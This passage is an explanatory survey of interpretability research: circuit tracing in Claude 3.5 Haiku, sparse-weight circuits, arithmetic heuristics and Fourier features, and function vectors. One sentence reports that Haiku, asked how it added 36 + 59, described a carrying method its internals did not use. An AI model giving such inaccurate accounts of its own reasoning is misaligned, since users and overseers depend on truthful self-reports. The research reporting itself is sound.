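- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

The sudden jump came after the network had gradually built the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute the process to weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights. The circle algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not grok. When they supplied enough training pairs, performance on old and new pairs improved together, without the delay.

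### Tracing a production model

A language model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model, is far too large for this kind of complete analysis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that describes how such a model handles one prompt at a time. The result is an attribution graph, and building it involves these steps:

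1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and record where each attention head draws its information from. Keep these attention patterns fixed from now on.
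3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the output of the real MLP layer. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a single connection weight, and the total input to a feature is the sum of the effects that arrive at it.
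5. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
6. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of features for Dallas activates a group for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate another group, which promotes naming a capital. The Texas group and the capital-naming group both activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

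The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself, having already settled the labels and groups. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. These results, together with the swap from Texas to California, are good evidence that Haiku processes the two parts of the question separately. The researchers could also swap in places that aren't American states, but they sometimes had to change the activations much more strongly. The mechanism therefore seems somewhat specialised for states and may not be a general procedure for looking up the capital of any region.

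Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line, which is surprising for a model that produces one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

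The method has serious gaps. Without the corrections in step 3, the largest substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly by construction, but nobody can interpret the error terms. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph includes the information that moved from "Dallas" to the last position but does not explain why the heads moved it.

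The substitute may also reach the right output by a different route from the original. Since a transcoder feature can write to many later layers and the training discourages active features, the substitute might represent two of the original's steps as one. For the Dallas prompt, this makes the direct connection from Dallas to Austin less certain than the route through Texas, which the experiments on Haiku mostly tested. The suppression experiments may also have put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, because the researchers pushed features to a negative multiple of their normal value.

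### Where the facts are

Attribution graphs show features for Texas leading to features for Austin, but the link between them must be somewhere in the weights. Many researchers answer that MLP layers act as key-value memories. This follows from rewriting the arithmetic of the layer. If x is the vector that enters it, then (leaving out constant terms)

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + f(k₃·x)v₃ + …

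Each term corresponds to one neuron. The key kᵢ is the neuron's incoming weights, and kᵢ·x is large when the input contains the pattern the key matches. The non-linear function f suppresses weak matches. The value vᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weights, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the strength of the match. In the simplest case, one key would match "Peru" together with "capital", and its value would point towards "Lima".

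This makes Chollet's comparison with a database concrete, including his claim that the store is continuous. A query can partly match many keys, and the layer then returns a blend of their values. But each entry holds a fixed vector, so it is more like one of word2vec's "magic vectors" with a condition attached than a complete program. A program in Chollet's sense would need many entries, probably in several layers, with attention heads to bring the inputs together.

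The equation holds for any standard MLP layer, whether or not people can interpret its keys and values. The evidence that such layers store facts comes from experiments, such as the one by Lv and colleagues on capitals in GPT-2 small. Each fact is unlikely to have its own neuron, because that model has 36,864 MLP neurons in total and also uses them for grammar, spelling and style. If features are in superposition, a fact will be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to store other things. The finding by Hochman and colleagues that many facts depend on vectors from more than one layer is consistent with this.

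### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Most of the methods above start from activations on particular inputs, although the account is about weights. One way to study weights directly is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so it is harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

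Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do each task well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model with the same overall error. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark needs only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head near the end of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position.

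A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. From this algorithm, the researchers correctly predicted two failures that few people would have thought to look for. The first occurs because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200, which is lower than the average for a single open bracket in a short text. The model can therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, as if it were flat. This error also appeared in dense models of similar ability. The second failure occurs when an earlier comment contains unmatched open brackets, which raise the average and can make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

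However, Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose circuits that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one and learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They described these results as preliminary.

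Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights can be interpreted across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places. For example, one weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". A weight passed if its rule applied to no more than half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

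| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new piece of text | Reliably, over ten new pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The drop from the first column to the last shows why explanations need to be checked on new text. Even in the best case, about 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable description, and a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The very low figures for dense models don't refute the circuits view. If features are in superposition, a single weight in a dense model serves many purposes, so one short rule shouldn't be able to describe it.

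For dense models, the alternative is to split the weights into better units after training. A weight matrix can be written in infinitely many ways as a sum of simple pieces, each of which measures how much of one direction is in its input and writes a corresponding amount of another direction to its output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for pieces such that the network needs as few as possible on any given input. Removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need should leave the output unchanged, so while fitting the pieces, their method searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

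They applied it to a language model trained on ordinary text, with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, but only 205 on average at any one token position. Many pieces were active on recognisable categories of input. In the attention layers, they typically extended over several heads, including those involved in moving information from the previous token, so a single head may be the wrong unit even for the first step of induction. In a version of Olah and colleagues' test, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and got the change they intended.

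The decomposition still loses a good deal of the model's performance. With all the pieces included, the model's average error was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces the method marked as necessary for each token, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The supposedly unnecessary pieces weren't fully removable either. A short search found combinations whose removal did moderate damage, and a longer search found ones whose removal destroyed the model's output, though Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition needs to withstand every such attack.

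By September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai had applied a related parameter decomposition method to a much larger model, the pretrained Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026). Their method ties each piece of the weights to the activation features that it reads or writes, which narrows down the many possible decompositions. They used it to recover mechanisms behind a circuit previously found in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

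## The view that models rely on many small rules, tested on arithmetic

Most of the circuits described so far each carry out one recognisable procedure. A model might instead get its answer by combining many simple rules, none of which could produce it alone. Each rule, which researchers call a heuristic, raises the scores of certain outputs when the input contains a particular pattern. Several rules apply to any given prompt, their effects add up, and the model produces the output with the highest total.

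Ordinary addition is a good test of this account because the alternatives are easy to state. To add two numbers from 0 to 300, a model could store a table with an answer for each of the 90,601 ordered pairs. It could use an algorithm, such as the school method of adding the units, carrying, and then adding the tens. Or it could combine rules like "if both numbers are odd, favour even answers" and "if both numbers are near 100, favour answers near 200". Unlike a table, these rules would also work for sums that the model never saw in training, but they could fail, for no obvious reason, on some sums that the school method would get right.

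### Finding the rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training on arithmetic and used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. These models treat each small whole number as one token, so they can give the answer in a single prediction. When searching for the mechanism, the researchers used only problems that the model got right.

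The researchers began with activation patching, which copies activations from one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", into the model's run on another, such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, and the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. This circuit kept about 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when every other head was fixed at its average activation.

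A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's vectors only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The researchers therefore patched individual MLP neurons in the later layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve performance, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. They then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and found these types of rule:

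- **Range:** a number lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** a number is even, say, or leaves 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** a number has a particular digit in a particular place, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- **Equal numbers:** both numbers in the problem are the same. In subtraction, this rule favours 0.
- **Several results:** the neuron favours a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type applies only to division.

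Range, remainder and digit rules can apply to either number in the problem or to the result. A neuron matched a rule if more than 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly fitted that rule, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one. These labels are only approximate, because the threshold is fairly lenient and there were many possible intervals and remainders to match.

A label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" describes when a neuron is active, but not how it detects that 226 − 68 falls in this range. Many neurons have labels of this kind. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to addition in Llama 3 8B. On bare sums, they counted 808 neurons with digit rules about the result but only 222 with digit rules about the numbers being added.

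### One sum, rule by rule

Nikankin and colleagues give examples of neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to sums such as 167 + 87 = 254. A neuron in layer 16 responds when one of the numbers being added is below about 100, as 87 is. A neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 167 and 87 do. Rules like these, about a single number, often don't favour the right answer directly and seem to supply information to later layers.

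A neuron in layer 31 responds when the result is roughly in the 250s, and the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are exactly 250 to 259. This neuron can't single out 254, but remainder rules can do the rest. Two numbers that each leave 2 when divided by 5 have a sum that leaves 4, and two odd numbers have an even sum. If we simplify by giving each rule one vote, the totals are:

| Possible answer | In the 250s | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Even | Votes |
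|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 252 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 253 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **254** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule boosts many wrong answers, but 254 is the only number that all three boost. In the real model, the boosts differ in size and many more neurons contribute.

### Removing the rules

If this account is right, removing a rule should mainly hurt the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given rule and compared 100 problems the rule covered with 100 it didn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on the others. The drop was partial because other rules still supported the right answer, and because some neurons didn't respond to problems their rule should have covered.

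The researchers also started from a single problem, used only its numbers and correct answer to predict which rules should matter, and switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. I find this the strongest evidence for the account, because they chose the neurons without checking which ones were active on that problem.

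The rules were much less useful for explaining the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rules covered the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because too few rules applied. The rules' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong, but that mostly restates that the model got them wrong.

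Finally, they checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism during training, as the circle algorithm replaced memorised answers in the small network that learned addition modulo 113. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They therefore found no sign of a competing mechanism. But the copy from step 23,000 was the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, so an earlier mechanism could have appeared and been replaced before then. Pythia-6.9B was also poor at arithmetic, with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B.

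### Waves, a helix and two paths

Other researchers have described addition in terms of waves. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with a very long period changes slowly, so it indicates a number's rough size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found both kinds in GPT-2-XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. Given "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Adding the five largest waves in the output was enough to single out 108.

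They tested this by filtering waves out of the components' outputs. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 5.9% without the long waves and to 27.1% without the short ones. As expected, removing long waves from the MLP layers produced answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit, and removing short waves from the attention layers produced errors smaller than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training. They propose that a model represents a number a by combining nine quantities: a itself, and

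cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one value of T, this would be a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step higher and further round. They replaced GPT-J's vector for a number with this nine-part approximation and measured how much it raised the score of the correct sum. The approximation raised it by 7.21, the real vector by 8.34, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09.

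They report that GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers convert it into an answer. They identify this with the circle algorithm from modular addition, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. The sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

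Lindsey and colleagues, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, use Anthropic's tracing method to graph how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when numbers ending in 6 and 9 are to be added and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which isn't what the graph shows.

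The model also uses the last-digit feature outside written sums, which it wouldn't do if it relied on a table of memorised sums. For example, the feature is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

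### Whether these describe one mechanism

I think these descriptions overlap a good deal. Take a neuron whose activity follows the wave

cos(2π(s − 4)/5)

where s is the sum. It peaks at 1 when s is 4, 9, 14 and so on up to 254 and beyond, and is 0.31 or lower for every other whole number. This neuron follows a wave with period 5, but it also fits the rule "the sum leaves 4 when divided by 5". Similarly, a range rule resembles one peak of a long wave. Haiku's last-digit path does the job of the short waves, and its rough path does the job of the long ones.

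The best evidence for combining them comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, that do much of the addition. Switching these off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its result to the directions that represent waves of the same period.

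Several of these researchers work at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as an example. The model computes the sum by solving several smaller problems at once. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10, and together with the longer periods these remainders identify 14. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow on a circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right remainder. The short periods seem to help separate neighbouring answers, as the extra frequencies did in the modular-addition network. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers.

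Each neuron in Llama has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results. In questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one set that responds mainly to the starting point and another that responds mainly to the number to be added. The trigonometric identities need products of this kind, so this finding begins to fill the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. In plain sums, though, every neuron mixes the two numbers, which makes the calculation harder to follow.

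The same neurons also help to answer "What month is six months after August?" Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. On month questions that Llama got wrong, the same test recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month. The researchers have not explained how the conversion works. They had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to steer the answer by changing them directly, so the answer must also depend on other information.

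These findings make the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* seem too strong, at least for addition. A model that computes several remainders and a rough size in parallel, then combines them, is following a step-by-step procedure, even if each neuron involved responds to a simple pattern. Nikankin and colleagues described the rules as an unordered combination, but the later work found distinct stages.

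But the waves don't explain everything. The 28 neurons are all in one layer, while the rules cover 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. Some rules don't match the periods above, such as one in subtraction that favours multiples of 8. On multiplication and whole-number division, the helix captured the model's number vectors less well than a standard statistical summary with no built-in waves. The rules may therefore describe the other operations better than the waves do.

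Researchers also disagree about which components compute the remainders. Zhou and colleagues attribute them mainly to attention layers, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama attribute them to MLP layers. This may simply be because they studied different models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studied models trained on addition from scratch and found that the way a model splits numbers into tokens matters a lot. Circular representations emerged when a number took up several tokens, because each token of the answer is then itself a remainder. When the sum fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Findings from Llama may therefore not hold for a model that reads numbers digit by digit.

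The mechanism seems to be shared between ways of writing the same problem. Naganna and colleagues compared bare symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama models, and found a shared set of neurons that was important in all three formats. Accuracy still varied a lot. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplication problems right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failures. However, those activations already favor the right answer, so this shows that later parts of the network can use them in either format, but doesn't explain why the failed run didn't produce them.

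### Accuracy on new sums

In his 2024 remarks about solving ax + b = c, Chollet also used addition as evidence. He said that language models needed millions of examples of digit addition and still reached only about 70% accuracy on new numbers. He didn't specify a model or how long the numbers were. The studies above give these figures for addition:

| Model | Numbers | Conditions | Accuracy | Source |
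|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0–260 | Further training on addition, new pairs | 99.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-2-XL | 0–260 | Trained only on addition, new pairs | 94.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 0–260 | Trained only on addition, new pairs | 54.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–99 | Prompt with instructions | 98.0% | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–300 | Bare prompt | 97% | Nikankin and colleagues |
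| GPT-J | 0–99 | Prompt with instructions | 80.5% | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| GPT-J | 0–300 | Bare prompt | 23% | Nikankin and colleagues |

Chollet's figure was therefore already too low in 2024 as a general claim about short numbers. The GPT-2-XL result is the most relevant, because the Llama models had probably seen many of the test sums in their training text. The researchers trained GPT-2-XL on 80% of the possible pairs, or tens of thousands of examples, and tested it on pairs they had held back. It had seen the individual numbers in other sums, so the result is evidence only about new pairs of familiar numbers. These tests also used numbers of at most three digits and required an answer in one step, so they don't measure how accuracy changes with longer numbers or when a model writes out its working.

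GPT-2 small's accuracy rose from 54% to 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed number vectors from a model already trained on general text. Those vectors contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The result suggests that some models do badly at arithmetic because they lack suitable representations of numbers. Once it had them, the same architecture learned an accurate procedure, although Chollet argued that learned functions are a poor way to represent exact procedures.

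### Rules beyond arithmetic

Some researchers extend the heuristics account to everything a language model does. On this view, each layer contains many simple functions, such as lookups and yes-or-no tests, and later layers build on their outputs. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, also relies on many heuristics. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. The board has only 64 squares, so a finite set of rules about particular lines could cover every position. Nikankin and colleagues consider the arithmetic result more surprising because no single heuristic is likely to work for all sums.

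The broad version of this view may be impossible to refute, because any computation can be broken into simple steps if their number is unlimited. To be testable, it needs limits, for example on how many earlier rules each rule depends on. The arithmetic version is easier to test because it specifies types of rule and predicts which neurons a given problem needs.

Critics reply that models also plan and search, which a collection of reflexes couldn't do. For example, Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. In a simpler example from arithmetic, Haiku correctly continues the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that its features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output "9", but also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step when the context calls for multiplication. This is evidence against the view that every rule acts directly on the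 next token, but not against the broad version of the view, because rules that feed into other rules could also carry out a plan or a search.

Simple rules are also easier for researchers to recognise than complicated mechanisms, so studies will tend to find them whatever else a model contains. In Llama 3 8B, about 9% of the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic fitted none of the rules, and the researchers couldn't identify a clear pattern when they examined those neurons' activity by hand.

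## Function vectors, the task representations found inside models

Chollet describes part of a prompt as a key that points to a stored program. In 2023, two groups independently found vectors inside language models that behave somewhat like such a key. When a prompt shows examples of a task, the model forms a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt, with no examples, often makes the model perform the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) called it a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

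### Extracting the vector

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first reports a simple experiment on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The researchers ran the model on prompts that list pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then gave the model single words with no examples and added the average at the same layer. GPT-J produced the opposite 24.3% of the time.

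The residual stream at that point also contains much that has nothing to do with opposites. To isolate the part that represents the task, they looked for the attention heads that bring it there from the examples. For opposites, the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on N prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, old →", using only prompts that it completes correctly. For each head j, average its output aⱼ at the last token:

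   āⱼ = (aⱼ(p₁) + aⱼ(p₂) + … + aⱼ(p_N)) / N

2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot → small, big → cold, old →", so that the pairs no longer show a consistent relation. The model now gives "young" a lower probability.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt q, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

   effect(j) = P("young" | q, with aⱼ replaced by āⱼ) − P("young" | q)

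   If the probability rises from 10% to 14%, for example, the effect is 0.04.
4. Repeat this for every head, over many shuffled prompts and many tasks, and average each head's effects. Keep the heads with the largest averages. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of its 448 heads.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the prompts about opposites:

   v = the sum of āⱼ over the chosen heads

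6. To use the vector, add it to the residual stream h at the last token of a new prompt, so that h becomes h + v. They usually did this about a third of the way up the network.

Step 4 averages over tasks, so the chosen heads are the same for opposites and capitals, and the two vectors differ only in what those heads output. The heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small"). Induction heads have a similar attention pattern, but some of the chosen heads don't show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

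Because the prompts are shuffled, the method tends to find heads that carry the relation between question and answer. A shuffled list of capitals still has only capitals as its answers, so a head that only signals "the answer is a city" adds little in step 3.

### What happens when researchers add it

Todd and colleagues focused on six tasks: opposites, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals. With no examples, GPT-J got 5.5% right on average. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%, while adding the simple average of the residual stream raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked on 34 other tasks, where accuracy averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama.

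These figures include only questions that the model already answered correctly when it saw ten examples. They therefore measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger, not whether it can add a new one. They are also averages, and results varied widely between tasks. For GPT-J, the vector for capitals reached 83.2%, the one for opposites 48.2% and the one for past tenses 19.7%.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences, not just lists of examples. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the word's opposite within five tokens. With the vector for opposites, it did so 61.1% of the time. The vector raised that rate from 2.4% to 52.7% even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The translation vector changed GPT-J's completion of "The word 'daily' means" from "every day" to "tous les jours". It sometimes made the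 model translate the rest of the sentence too, so its effect was broader than the one-word task in the examples.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether tasks can be added and subtracted, as word2vec does with words. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one or name the capital of the first one. They combined the vectors for these tasks to ask for the capital of the last country:

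v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks of this kind, all applied to the last item in a list. Here the researchers counted every question, including those the model gets wrong when given examples.

| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted for this task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
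| First letter, capitalised | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The combined vector worked better than giving the model ten examples on three tasks. In the capitals task, the model evidently could pick the last country and name its capital, but it often failed to infer from examples that it should do both. On the other five tasks, the combined vector did worse than the examples, sometimes much worse, so vector arithmetic is not a general method for combining tasks.

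### Replacing the whole hidden state

The other group, Hendel, Geva and Globerson, replaced the whole residual stream at one position without selecting any heads, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Suppose the task is to name the colour of a fruit or vegetable. They would run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the vector at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer. They would then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the vector at the arrow with the saved one. If the model answers "Yellow", the saved vector must have carried the task, because the second prompt contains no examples. The vector can't contain the answer for corn, because the first prompt asked about plum.

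Across 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models, the method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without examples or the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

In a second experiment, the prompt showed examples of one task while the researchers patched in the vector for another. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising a letter, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. Without the patch, it had followed the examples 92% of the time. With past tenses in the examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model followed the vector 95% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples in these runs, but their output depended mostly on the vector.

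Taking the whole residual stream is less selective than taking the output of ten heads. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the task vectors models form by themselves are often weak and mixed with information about the query.

### Whether the vector is the program

These results could mean that the vector is a stored program that the later layers run, much as an interpreter runs the text it receives. They could also mean that the procedure is in the weights of the later layers and the vector only selects it. Todd and colleagues take the second view and compare the vector to a function reference in a programming language, which lets one part of a program call a function without containing its code.

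The second view is clearly right for capital cities. The vector produces correct answers for countries that weren't in the prompts researchers used to make it, so those facts must come from the weights. This argument is weaker for a task like capitalising a word, which needs few facts, because a short code might specify the whole procedure.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector simply raises the scores of all likely answers. They decoded the vectors as if they were final outputs. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the opposites vector gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". They then built new vectors that decode to the same words with nearly identical probabilities. For opposites, accuracy without examples was 48.2% with the original vector, 4.8% with a new vector that matched its top 100 words, and 39.6% with one that matched the entire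 vocabulary. For capitals, the corresponding figures were 83.2%, 58.1% and 29.0%. The new vectors were less accurate in every case, so a function vector contains something beyond its list of likely answers.

The function vector for opposites cannot be a fixed shift like word2vec's gender vector, because the same vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Its effect must depend on how later layers combine it with the word in the prompt.

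Function vectors work best when added in the early or middle layers and have almost no effect near the top of the network, which shows that the later layers do necessary work. Todd and colleagues' last argument is that the vector must trigger non-linear computation, because a purely linear effect would survive equally well from any layer. That premise is too strong, since the effect could depend on a linear transformation in the later layers, which a vector added above them would miss.

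### Training a vector directly

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested linearity more directly. They added an arbitrary vector to the residual stream and adjusted it by gradient descent to raise the probability of the right answers, keeping the model's weights fixed. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors trained this way averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, while both kinds of extracted vector averaged about 37%. The trained vectors also worked fairly well in late layers, where extracted vectors fail.

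The trained vectors act largely through attention heads above the layer where the researchers add them. Switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most did far more damage than switching off a random 10%. The combined effect of the layers was close to linear, though. Yang and colleagues fitted one matrix W that predicts the change in the final residual stream from the added vector θ:

change in final residual stream ≈ Wθ

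A vector rebuilt from this matrix worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. The matrix mainly rotates vectors trained for early layers towards the answer words. Vectors trained for late layers already point that way, and the remaining layers mostly stretch them.

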